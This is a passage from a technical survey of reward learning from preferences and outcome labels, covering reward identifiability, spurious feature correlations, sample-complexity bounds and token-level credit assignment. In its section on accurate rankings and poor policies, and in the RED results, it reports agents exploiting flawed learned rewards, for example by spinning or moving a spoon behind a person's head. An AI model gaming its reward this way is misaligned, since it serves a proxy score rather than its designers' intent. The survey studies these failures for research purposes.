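| Data | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of trajectories | Potentials that are 0 in all starting states |
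| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | Potentials that are equal in all starting states |
| Choices between lotteries over trajectories | The same potentials, and the scale of the rewards |
| Error-free comparisons of trajectories | At least the same potentials and the scale, and possibly more |
| Noisy comparisons of excerpts of any length | Nothing, for steps that can occur |

The first four kinds of data also do not determine the rewards for steps that the agent can never reach. The result for excerpts looks surprisingly strong because it allows raters to compare a single step with an empty excerpt. The empty excerpt is worth 0, so how often raters prefer the step determines its reward. Raters rarely see such pairs, and the result assumes that they judge excerpts by partial return.

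Noisy comparisons of trajectories are therefore enough to find the best policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons may not be enough if chance affects the results, as in the earlier gamble example.

A harmless ambiguity in the rewards can become harmful when the environment changes. If the floor was always dry during training, the comparisons contain no information about the reward for a step on a wet floor, and the network's estimate depends on how it generalises. Skalse and colleagues also prove a stronger result for any data that depends on the rewards only through Q-values, such as regret, which is a difference between Q-values.

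Suppose a robot's action leads to a full cup or a spilled one with equal probability. Rewards of 4 for the full cup and −4 for the spill average 0, and so do rewards of −4 and 4. The Q-values are the same, so comparisons based on regret can't distinguish the two sets of rewards. But if someone repairs the robot so that it stops spilling, the action is worth 4 under the first set and −4 under the second. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) also notes that regret is better than partial return for identifying rewards. This advantage therefore holds for finding the best policy in the training environment, but it doesn't guarantee that the learned reward will work elsewhere.

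### When two features always occur together

The theoretical results assume that raters eventually compare every possible trajectory. Real datasets contain only a small selection of trajectories, in which two features may always occur together. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison, the robot picks up a large red box in one trajectory and a small blue box in the other, and the rater prefers the large box.

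Suppose the reward model gives w₁ points for being large and w₂ points for being red. The difference between the two sequences is always w₁ + w₂. If the data fit a difference of 2, the weights could be 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or −1 and 3. These all make the same predictions for every pair in the data. But if the robot has to choose between a large blue box and a small red one, the difference is w₁ − w₂, which is 2, 0 or −4. With the first weights the robot picks the large box, with the second it has no preference, and with the third it picks the small one. More comparisons of the same kind can't determine which weights are right.

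If every robot that makes the detour also sets the cup down gently, comparisons with other robots determine only the combined reward of the two steps. This is harmless as long as the agent takes both steps or neither, but an agent that can take one without the other may collect reward for a step that nobody wanted.

Hwang and colleagues tested this in a robot simulator with two cubes of different sizes. A program always preferred the trajectory that handled the larger cube. During training, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick it up or pull it, and always blue when the task was to push or place it. The researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows the percentage of pairs that reward models working from camera images ranked correctly.

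| Task | Trained on one task, same colours | Trained on one task, swapped colours | Trained on four tasks, swapped colours | Trained on four tasks with reasons, swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 83.3 | 16.7 | 53.3 | 96.0 |
| Push | 100.0 | 61.0 | 86.7 | 100.0 |
| Place | 98.0 | 46.0 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| Pull | 100.0 | 5.3 | 58.7 | 98.0 |

For pulling, the model was right in 5.3 percent of cases, far worse than guessing, so it had learned to use colour. Training on all four tasks helped, because red went with the larger cube in two tasks and with the smaller one in the other two. When the models received numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images, the results were less extreme. Accuracy with swapped colours was 54.0 percent for picking up and 98.7 percent for pushing. The comparisons fit size and colour equally well in every case, so the network and its inputs determine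 which one the model uses.

The last column comes from a method that adds a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space that the reward model uses to represent trajectories. The method splits each trajectory's score into a part along this direction and a remainder. Training makes the first part explain the preference and keeps the remainders of the two trajectories equal. In the version without images, adding reasons to a quarter of the pairs raised accuracy on picking up from 54.0 to 78.3 percent. A program wrote both the reasons and the labels, and people's reasons may be less reliable.

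In language models, length and style cause similar problems. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to filter such features out of the reward model's representation of a response. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) instead uses pairs of equally good responses, selecting those that most reduce the model's reliance on irrelevant features. This works for the same reason as the tie in the robot example. If a long answer and a short one are equally good, a model that favours length gives the long one too high a probability of being preferred, and the update lowers the score for length.

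### Accurate rankings and poor policies

The standard test of a reward model is how often it ranks new pairs of trajectories correctly. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the first systematic study of models that pass this test and still produce bad behaviour. It used three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The researchers added varying amounts of noise to a skilled policy to produce trajectories of different quality, and a program labelled 52,326 pairs per task by true return. Only 324 trajectories are needed to form that many pairs, so the data cover less behaviour than 52,326 separate pairs would.

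The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. Tien and colleagues then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly (%) | Success with learned reward (%) | Success with true reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

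In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse agent the higher score. In the reaching task, it gave 45.0 to the agent trained on the learned reward and 3.4 to the agent trained on the true reward. The worse agent's performance therefore does not seem to come from the reinforcement learning algorithm failing to find a policy with a high learned reward.

The reaching agent folded its arm and spun. In the training data, speed and true reward had a slight positive correlation, so the network had learned a small reward for speed. Suppose it adds 0.1 points per unit of speed, and the speeds in the recordings differ by at most 1. The error is at most 0.1 points per step and rarely changes the order of two recordings. But an agent that spins at a speed of 50 gains 5 points per step, which may be more than it loses by missing the target. New test pairs from the same source don't reveal the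 error, because none contain a fast spin.

In the recordings of the feeding task, the spoon almost always approached from in front of the face. The network learned to reward a lower signed distance to the mouth, which fits those recordings, but the agent could lower that distance further by moving the spoon behind the person's head. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching agent, but it didn't solve this problem because position is relevant to the feeding task.

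Tien and colleagues also found that some reward models with 99.5 percent accuracy on validation data led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5 percent. In another version of the feeding task, the reward model's input left out the food. The agent trained on it brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling the food, and succeeded 4.0 percent of the time, compared with 97.3 percent when nothing was left out.

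All these comparisons came from a fixed set of recordings. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, kept collecting comparisons while their agent learned, so their raters could have seen the arm spinning and rejected it.

Later studies find that a reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences helps indicate how well it will train a policy, but is not enough on its own. In *ResponseRank* (2025), reward models with higher accuracy generally led to better policies in simulated walking, swimming and driving tasks. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), two language reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters predicted preferences about equally well, but the larger one was clearly better for reinforcement learning.

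Nie and colleagues argue that a verdict on a whole attempt doesn't show when progress occurred, because a failed attempt can contain progress and a successful one can contain setbacks. On four simulated tasks, they gave reward models the same initial training and then added different kinds of feedback. Information about stalls, setbacks and recoveries within a trajectory improved the resulting policies more than preferences between whole trajectories did.

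### Checks on a learned reward model

A more demanding test uses pairs that separate features that usually occur together, as with the swapped colours. The designer has to suspect the confusion to build these pairs. Training an agent doesn't require that guess, because the agent finds errors that raise its score. Researchers can then check whether the reward model prefers the agent's behaviour to a good reference trajectory, and whether people agree.

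Even when the true reward is available for comparison, how close a learned reward is to it can depend on the behaviour used to compare them. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards with EPIC, which is unaffected by scale and potential-based shaping. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from perfect labels on the steps in the training data, but further from it on the steps that agents took during reinforcement learning.

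*From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends checking calibration, or whether the model's predicted probabilities match how often raters choose each sequence. Calibration tests the spacing of the totals, while accuracy tests only their order.

The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, or TAC, summarises how well a reward function reproduces a set of preferences. Muslimani and colleagues compute it from the returns of each pair:

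TAC = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

Here P is the number of pairs on which the returns and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in their returns, and Y is the number that only the person calls equal. If the returns and the person agree on eight pairs and disagree on two, with no ties, TAC is 0.6. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement.

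Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to adjust the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers had chosen the better landing in each of 15 pairs of videos. Five participants saw only the returns that their weights gave each landing, and six also saw the TAC. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 20 percent of the time in the first group and 63 percent in the second. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the standard errors were about 20 points.

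They also turned TAC into a loss function, Soft-TAC, by replacing each agreement or disagreement with a smooth curve. A comparison still pushes every step score in a sequence equally hard. If D is the return of the preferred sequence minus the return of the other, the push is α(1 − tanh²(αD)), where α sets the curve's steepness. At D = −5, the model strongly contradicts the label, yet with α = 1 the push is only about 0.0002, compared with 0.99 under the cross-entropy loss. Mislabelled pairs therefore do less damage, but a correct label also does little to fix a large error.

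A perfect TAC doesn't show that the step scores are right. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, with error-free labels and a very steep curve, all reward functions that order every pair correctly are equally good under Soft-TAC. Kharyal and colleagues prove a similar result for their ranked ratings, and add that no other loss could narrow this set of reward functions without further assumptions. Both solutions to the puzzle with four unknown scores have a TAC of 1, and so does the version in which b is 100 better than c.

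### A counterexample with correct comparisons

When several reward functions rank every pair correctly, the Bradley–Terry loss can still favor the wrong one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) constructs a task with one decision and three actions. The first action is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. One demonstrator always takes the first action and another always takes the third. Two more take the first action occasionally and the second otherwise. If we set "occasionally" to 5 percent, their average reward is 0.05.

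The data consist of three comparisons, in which each of the other demonstrators beats the one who always takes the third action. All three are correct. The learned rewards can't be negative and have to add up to 1, and the loss compares the demonstrators' average rewards. Under the true rewards, the probability of all three answers is

sigmoid(0.05) × sigmoid(0.05) × sigmoid(1) = 0.19

If the second action is worth 1 and the others 0, it is

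sigmoid(0.95) × sigmoid(0.95) × sigmoid(0) = 0.26

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the second set of rewards is the best possible fit. It gives the best action a score of 0. The second action gets most of the credit because two of the three winning demonstrators mostly took it.

The data do not show that the best demonstrator is better than the two mixed ones. If we add those two comparisons, the same calculation gives the true rewards, 1, 0 and 0. The alternative method that Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues propose also needs more than the three comparisons, namely an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. In this example the limit for the best demonstrator is 0, so the method starts with the information that always taking the first action is optimal.

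## The cost in data of one label per sequence

Even unlimited comparisons leave some step rewards undetermined, and real datasets are limited. A 20-step trajectory could come with 20 rewards, but outcome supervision gives it only one label. The learner might need 20 times as many trajectories, or far more, because it also has to work out which steps contributed to the total. In theory, the number of trajectories needed increases by a factor that depends on the task, from a modest one to one that doubles with every extra step.

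### Horizon and coverage

The *horizon* H is the number of steps in a trajectory. Most of the results below concern *offline* learning, in which the learner receives a fixed set of recordings and can't try actions itself. What it can learn depends on *coverage*, which is how well the recordings represent the behaviour of the policy it is evaluating.

Single-step coverage compares how often a policy takes an action in a situation with how often that action is taken there in the recordings. The coefficient C is the largest ratio of the first frequency to the second over all situations and actions, so a small C means good coverage. Suppose a robot passes 20 junctions. In the recordings it turns left or right at random, and both turns lead to the same next junction. A policy that always turns right takes that turn twice as often as in the recordings, so C = 2. But the robot turns right all 20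 times in only one of every 2²⁰ (1,048,576) recordings, so the ratio for whole trajectories is 1,048,576.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that data covering single steps are enough for learning from whole-sequence labels, even if the data don't cover whole trajectories. This isn't obvious, because a reward model can predict the total rewards of the recorded trajectories well and still be wrong about a trajectory that the recordings almost never contain.

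### Filling in the missing rewards

Their method turns labels for sequences into labels for steps:

1. Split the recordings into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the step reward function whose sums come closest to the recorded totals, as measured by squared error.
3. Use this function to fill in a reward for every step in the second half.
4. Run an ordinary offline learning algorithm on the second half, as if someone had recorded those rewards.

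If the totals lie between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's expected return is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C · log(M/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of trajectories, M is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Reducing the error to at most ε therefore requires about H³C · log(M/δ)/ε² trajectories. With 20 junctions, H³C is 16,000, while the ratio for whole trajectories is more than a million.

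Errors in step rewards that cancel in one recording's total can still make other totals wrong. Suppose the reward model gives one step 5 points too many and a later step 5 too few, so the total is right. Suppose also that many recordings, with different beginnings and endings, pass through a junction between the two steps, and that how a recording continues doesn't depend on how it arrived. If some endings have no matching error, the overrated beginning will also occur with them, and those totals will be wrong. All the totals are right only if the error shifts a constant from one step to the next. Such a shift is harmless, and it also leaves the total right for any other policy that passes through the junction.

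For example, suppose the model overrates every right turn by 0.01 and underrates every left turn by 0.01. For the policy that always turns right, the errors add up to 0.2. In the recordings they partly cancel, leaving a typical error of √20 × 0.01, or about 0.045. The squared errors differ by a factor of 20 rather than a million, so a model that fits the recordings closely can't be very wrong about this policy.

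*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the proof and lowers the upper bound on this factor from H³C to HC. For the 20 junctions, HC is 40, and the paper's more detailed formula gives 21.

The method fixes the reward function before the algorithm chooses a policy, so the recordings have to cover every policy the algorithm might choose. *Pessimistic* methods evaluate each policy using unfavourable rewards that still fit the data, so they don't choose a policy merely because there is little data on it. They need good coverage of only the best policy.

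### How the cost grows with length

Jia and colleagues conclude that whole-sequence labels are no harder to learn from than step rewards, apart from factors that grow as a power of H, which can still add many trajectories. Ren and Xie determine that power for goals that are sums of step rewards. Their pessimistic algorithm learns the step rewards and the values together and needs about H⁴C/ε² trajectories. They also prove that every algorithm needs at least H⁴/ε² trajectories on some task, even when C is at most 2.

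The cited lower bound for learning from step rewards is H³/ε². With ten steps, that is 1,000/ε², compared with 10,000/ε² for one label per sequence, or ten times as much data, ignoring constants and logarithms. The gap between the hardest tasks of each kind could be smaller, because learning from step rewards may need more data than the lower bound.

The two papers scale rewards differently, so their formulas can't be compared directly. Jia and colleagues let the total reward range from 0 to 1, while Ren and Xie let each step's reward range from 0 to 1, so the total over H steps can reach H. An error of ε on Ren and Xie's scale is therefore an error of ε/H on the scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, Ren and Xie's H⁴/ε² becomes H²/ε², which is smaller than Jia and colleagues' earlier H³/ε² by a factor of H.

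The tasks Ren and Xie use to prove their lower bound are as simple as the robot's junctions, with one situation per step, two actions and no randomness in what follows. They need so much data because the labels can be very noisy. Ren and Xie assume only that a label lies between 0 and H and is right on average. If H is 10, a trajectory worth 6 points could have a label of 10 in 60 percent of cases and 0 in the rest.

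A rough calculation then gives the fourth power of H. Such labels have a standard deviation of up to H/2. To compare left and right at one junction, the learner can average the labels of the n/2 or so recordings that turned each way. The difference between the averages has an error of about H/√n, so the learner may choose the wrong turn where the true difference is about that size. If it loses H/√n at each of H junctions, it loses H²/√n in total, and keeping that loss below ε takes H⁴/ε² recordings.

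With exact totals, 11 suitably chosen trajectories would be enough to solve the same task for ten junctions. They would give 11 equations for 11 unknowns: the difference in reward between left and right at each junction, and one overall constant. Much of the data is therefore needed because the labels are noisy, and one careful score for a sequence can be as informative as many careless ones.

### Comparisons instead of totals

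For comparisons between trajectories, Ren and Xie replace squared error with the Bradley–Terry loss and obtain the same leading term as before, up to constants that describe the rater. These constants depend on H but not on the amount of data, and they can be enormous.

The amount of information in a comparison depends on P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the rater prefers the first trajectory. This is 0.25 when the returns are equal, 0.105 when they differ by 2 and 0.000045 when they differ by 10. When one trajectory is far better, nearly every rater prefers it, so the comparison gives little information about how much better it is. Ren and Xie's guarantee uses the smallest possible value of P(1 − P). With ten steps and the usual Bradley–Terry formula, this multiplies the guaranteed number of comparisons by about 44,000.

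Jia and colleagues' guarantee for comparisons has a similar factor, which grows exponentially with the range of returns. They attribute this growth to the Bradley–Terry model itself. However, the guarantee covers the worst case. If the two sequences in most pairs are of similar quality, each comparison is much more informative than in the worst case.

### When every step must succeed

Far more data is needed when the goal is a product, as in tasks that fail if any step fails. For example, a lock might have 20 switches and open only when all 20 are in the right position. The recordings contain random attempts, each labelled "open" or "shut". Single steps are covered as well as at the junctions, with C = 2, but this coverage hardly helps.

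Only one of the 1,048,576 possible settings of the 20 switches opens the lock. An attempt with 19 correct switches gets the same label as an attempt with none, and each failure rules out only one setting. A success would reveal the whole code, but 100,000 random attempts have only about a 9 percent chance of including one. With a separate label for each switch, one attempt would be enough to find the code. A few dozen random attempts would be enough if the label were the number of correct switches, because every switch affects that number.

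Ren and Xie prove that for goals of this kind there are tasks on which any offline learner's expected shortfall is at least

¼ × (1 − n / 2^(H−1))

where the best possible score is 1. Bringing the shortfall below 1/8 takes at least 2^(H−2) trajectories. That is 262,144 for 20 steps, and it doubles with every further step.

They also give conditions under which other goals remain learnable. One condition uses the ratio of differences in step rewards to the differences they make to the labels. For two codes that differ in one switch, this ratio is 1 if the label counts correct switches and 524,288 if the label is only "open" or "shut". The amount of data required stays polynomial if this ratio is small for all pairs of reward functions, a similar ratio for the value estimates is small, and the goal can be computed step by step in a suitable form. The learner also has to know the aggregation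 rule in advance.

The amount of data needed is exponential because successes are rare in the recordings. If the attempts came from someone who sets each switch correctly 95 percent of the time, 36 percent would open the lock, and three attempts would probably include a success. Whole-sequence labels can therefore work for a product of step outcomes when the starting policy already succeeds fairly often.

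### Learning by trial and error

An agent that collects its own data can choose which trajectories to label. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020), such an agent receives only the sum of the rewards after each trajectory. Each sum gives a linear equation in the rewards. If the agent visited one state-action pair three times and another once, the sum is three times the first pair's reward plus the second's, with some noise. The agent estimates all the rewards by least squares and favours policies that might earn a high total reward.

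For a finite number of states and actions, they prove that the agent's total shortfall over K attempts grows with √K, so the average shortfall per attempt shrinks towards zero. Their method with the best guarantee must solve a generally intractable problem before each attempt. A faster method adds random noise to the estimated rewards and plans as if they were correct, but its guarantee is weaker. They leave open how much of the gap between this and learning from step rewards is unavoidable.

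Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, reduce the feedback to one label per attempt, good or bad. The probability of "good" is the sigmoid of a score for the whole trajectory. The bound on the shortfall again grows with the square root of the number of attempts, but it contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the size of the scores, much as the bound for comparisons does.

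In this setting, the best action can depend on what has already happened, even if the score is the sum of the step rewards. Suppose the last step offers a choice between 0 points and a gamble that wins or loses 2 points with equal probability. With a score of −3 so far, gambling raises the chance of a "good" label from 5 to 14 percent. With a score of 3, it lowers the chance from 95 to 86 percent. An agent that maximised the expected score would be indifferent in both cases.

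*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to problems with very many states. When totals are between 0 and 1, its algorithm needs a number of attempts proportional to H³/ε², multiplied by the complexity of the candidate functions and by a measure of how well one dataset could cover all the policies under consideration. This is about H times as many attempts as with step rewards. The paper also proves a similar result for comparisons.

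Their algorithm fits the reward model and the value estimates jointly. They show that fitting the reward model first and then using it to explore can fail no matter how many attempts the agent makes, because the agent may stay in situations that never reveal the model's errors. This result is relevant because reward models are usually fitted separately in practice, but it comes from a specially constructed task.

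Chen, Jia and colleagues also construct two-step tasks in which the goal is a sum and the reward depends on d features through a known type of formula. With step rewards, an agent can use that formula to learn from about d²/ε² attempts, even though no dataset covers all the policies well. With totals alone, it still needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d. Good coverage matters more when the learner sees only totals, because knowing the form of the reward function may no longer make up for poor coverage.

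### How far back a final label reaches

The results so far measure how much return the learner loses. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how many final outcomes it takes to tell whether a particular step was good or bad. The longer the process continues after the step, the less the outcome depends on it. If at most a fraction η of the distinguishing signal survives each later step, judging step t takes at least

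(1 − e)² / (η^(H−t) · Δ²)

outcomes. Here e is the allowed error and Δ² measures how strongly a good and a bad step differ in their immediate results.

Suppose a solution is either on track or off track and has a 5 percent chance of switching between the two at each step. Then η = (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81. After 20 more steps, 1.5 percent of the signal remains, so judging the original step takes about 68 times as many outcomes as judging it immediately.

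For a fixed number of outcomes n, the formula gives a *critical horizon* of roughly ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η) steps. With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, this is about 109 steps if η is 0.9 and 32 if η is 0.7. Doubling the data adds fewer than seven steps if η is 0.9 and about two if η is 0.7. Running many continuations from the same point helps only up to a limit. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, they provide at most as much information as ten independent continuations, however many are run.

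Emadi reconciles this with the polynomial guarantees by arguing that they don't apply in this setting, because coverage gets exponentially worse with length. Emadi's bound also differs from those guarantees in what it covers, which is tests that use only the final outcomes. A learner that also uses the states in between may need fewer labels, because it can learn how states follow one another without any labels.

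A step that is hard to judge may also matter little. In the example with a 5 percent chance of switching, a mistake made 100 steps before the end changes the probability of success by less than 0.003 percentage points. Under the current policy, the learner therefore loses almost nothing by misjudging that step. The step would matter more if the policy later became better at staying on track, and the old outcomes would then be a poor guide to its effect.

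### Reward classes and text generation

The offline guarantees assume that the true reward function is among the candidates, which rules out raters who judge by history that the state leaves out. The amount of data needed also depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. This logarithm is small for a short list, but if each of H steps can independently have one of two reward settings, there are 2^H candidates and the logarithm grows in proportion to H. Ren and Xie also require the set of candidate value functions to be approximately closed under the algorithm's updates.

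Coverage is the main difficulty for language models. Errors couldn't cancel unnoticed at the junctions because different beginnings led to the same state. In text generation, the state is usually defined as every token so far, so different beginnings never lead to the same state, and the last state and action together contain the entire response. Coverage of single steps is therefore no better than coverage of whole trajectories, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. They expect their bounds to be more useful in areas such as robotics, where different paths can reach the same state.

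Training with one label per response can still work well for text. Yuan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 17,400 mathematics problems, checking only the final answers. Their method treats the model's outputs as Q-values and adjusts them to agree with the outcome over the whole response. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 25.8 percent to 45.4 percent with four responses per problem, and to 42.9 percent with one.

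Two features of the experiment probably eased the coverage problem. The model wrote new responses throughout training, so it learned from text close to what it would currently produce. It also solved some of the problems from the start, so correct answers weren't as rare as open locks. Yuan and colleagues didn't train a version with step rewards, so their results don't show how much data such rewards would have saved.

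## Turning a whole-sequence score into credit for its parts

When a language model writes a solution of 500 tokens, a checker or a reward model may return a single number. But the policy update needs a number for every token, because it changes the probability of each token separately:

update = Σ (credit of token t) × ∇ log π(token t | everything before it)

Moving the network's weights in the direction of the gradient ∇ log π makes that token more likely. The update moves them in that direction if the token's credit is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

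### The same credit for every token

The simplest choice is to give every token the score of the whole response. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for training reasoning models, first adjusts that score using a group of responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the response gets the result, called the advantage, as its credit. If one of four solutions is correct and the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, every token in the correct solution gets 1.73 and every token in the others gets −0.58. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that when researchers apply GRPO to an agent's whole trajectory, all its actions likewise share one advantage.

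This method rewards a pointless detour if the solution ends well. But over many responses, a phrase that makes no difference appears in both good and bad solutions, so the positive and negative updates to it cancel. The credits are roughly right on average but very noisy, and the noise grows with length. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, points out that the variance of a sum of T terms includes T(T−1)/2 covariances between pairs of terms. If the terms tend to vary together, the variance of the update grows with T².

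### Critics and fresh rollouts

A *critic* is a second network that predicts the final score from an unfinished response. The credit for a step is the prediction after it minus the prediction before it, which estimates the step's advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used for InstructGPT, assigns credit this way.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) replaces the critic with sampling. After each reasoning step, the current model finishes the solution nine times, and the share of correct answers estimates the value at that point. In one example, the model must find a/b given that (2 − 7i)(a + bi) is purely imaginary. Its chance of success is 40 percent at the start and doesn't change when it writes that it will expand the product. Once it has expanded the product correctly, it always succeeds. The expansion therefore gets a credit of 0.6 and the other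 four steps get 0, whereas GRPO would give all five the same credit.

To check the estimates, Kazemnejad and colleagues ran 256 continuations from each step with a 7-billion-parameter model. The nine-sample estimates were off by 0.03 on average and the critic's by 0.11. When they sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critic picked the best one barely more often than chance for most of training.

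Nine samples still give only a rough estimate for any one step, with a typical error of 0.17 if the true chance of success is one half. But these errors have no systematic direction, so they average out over many updates, while a critic can be wrong in the same way every time. Rollouts also require restarting the task from the middle. This is easy with text, because the program can feed the unfinished solution back to the model, but most other reinforcement learning environments can restart only from the beginning.

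### Crediting an action only with what follows

If single steps have their own rewards, training can use them to reduce the noise. An action can't change the rewards that came before it, so its credit should be its *reward-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from that step onward. The careful robot with the cup earned −1, 0 and 4. Crediting each step with the return gives 3, 3 and 3, while crediting each with its reward-to-go gives 3, 4 and 4.

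Leaving out the earlier rewards doesn't change the average update. By the time the agent reaches a state, they add up to some number c, whichever action it takes next. Their average contribution to the update is

c · Σ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = c · ∇ Σ π(a|s) = c · ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over the possible actions. The earlier rewards do add noise, however. Suppose a first step earns 10 or −10 by luck, and the agent then chooses between an action worth 1 and one worth −1. The reward-to-go of the better action is always 1, but its total is 11 or −9. After 100 trials of each action, the difference between the average totals has a typical error of 1.4, when the true difference is 2. Jang makes this point to correct an earlier statement that treating each token as a separate action makes the update noisier.

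If the only reward comes at the end, every token's reward-to-go is the final score, so this method gives the same credits as before. To benefit from it, researchers first have to divide the final score among the steps.

### Dividing the total without changing it

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) calls two tasks return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. Both tasks then have the same best policy, because the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. A *reward redistribution* meets this condition if it moves reward between the steps of each trajectory without changing the total. *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to trajectories in which each stretch of steps gets its own score. It also finds that good redistributions are harder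 to learn when the stretches are longer.

RUDDER trains a network on completed trajectories to predict the final return after every step. The credit for a step is the change in the prediction. Suppose the prediction is 0 at the start and then 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7 after the three steps. The credits are

0.2 − 0 = 0.2

0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7

0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2

and they add up to 0.7. The second step helped most and the third was a small setback. If the actual return is 1 instead of 0.7, the remaining 0.3 has to go somewhere too, or the total changes.

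The rewards-to-go of these credits are 0.7, 0.5 and −0.2, each equal to the final score minus the prediction made just before the step. Redistributing the score by differences therefore has the same effect as subtracting a critic's prediction from the final score.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the ideal credit is the difference between consecutive Q-values. If 0.9 is the true average final score after the second step, the later credits average 0, and the agent can judge an action by its immediate credit alone, averaged over many attempts. Poorer redistributions keep the same best policy but slow learning. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than standard methods, and on Atari games it helped most where rewards came late. *Align-RUDDER* (2020) adapts the idea to learn from a few demonstrations by lining up their matching events.

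A redistribution can preserve every total and still train the model towards worse choices if a step's credit depends on later steps. Suppose that after the same first token, choosing X as the second token gives a total of 1, and choosing Y gives 0.9. The redistribution splits X's total into 0.9 for the first token and 0.1 for the second, and Y's into 0.1 and 0.8. At the second token, X's reward-to-go is 0.1 and Y's is 0.8, so training favours Y, although X has the higher total. Choosing X also raised the first token's credit, but reward-to-go excludes earlier rewards on the assumption that later choices can't change them.

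In *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019) derive the general rule that a credit has to count towards every action up to the last one it depends on. A step's credit should therefore depend only on that step and earlier ones. They use a network that can't use later steps and train it so that its step credits add up to the final score. They can also correct for any remaining difference by giving it to every step, as GRPO does with the whole score.

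### Token credits from an ordinary reward model

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies prefix differences to an existing reward model. Such a model normally scores only the finished response, but its output layer can produce a number after every token. RED credits each token with the change in that number. The credits add up to the response's score minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for all responses to that prompt, so subtracting it doesn't change which response is best.

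The weakness is that the reward model was never trained to score unfinished text. It may give half a sentence a low score for being incomplete, then credit the next few words for completing it. Such errors don't change the best policy, but they make the credits less useful.

Li and colleagues trained three language models to answer questions, using PPO with and without RED. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those the same model gave before reinforcement learning. The table gives the average reward-model score and the trained model's win percentage minus its loss percentage in GPT-4's comparisons.

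| Starting model | Reward score, PPO | Reward score, PPO with RED | Wins minus losses, PPO | Wins minus losses, PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.46 | 3.48 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 3.97 | 5.63 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.16 | 4.50 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

RED raised the reward score every time, but GPT-4's evaluations showed a clear improvement only for the oldest model. Finer credit helps the policy increase the reward model's score, even where that score is wrong.

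Li and colleagues also added random noise to the token credits and adjusted the last credit to keep the total the same. Even when the noise was as large as the variation among the credits, RED did better than giving the whole score to the last token, so the credits don't have to be accurate to help.

In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) instead use the reward model's attention weights to divide the score among tokens. These weights add up to 1 and determine how much the network draws on each token when it computes the final score. A token with a weight of 0.3 gets 30 percent of the score. All the credits have the same sign, so even the worst sentence in a response with a positive score gets positive credit.

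Chan and colleagues argue that this method is a form of potential-based shaping and so leaves the best policy unchanged. But a potential can depend only on the text so far, while the attention weights and the final score depend on the finished response. The method can therefore fail in the same way as the example with X and Y.

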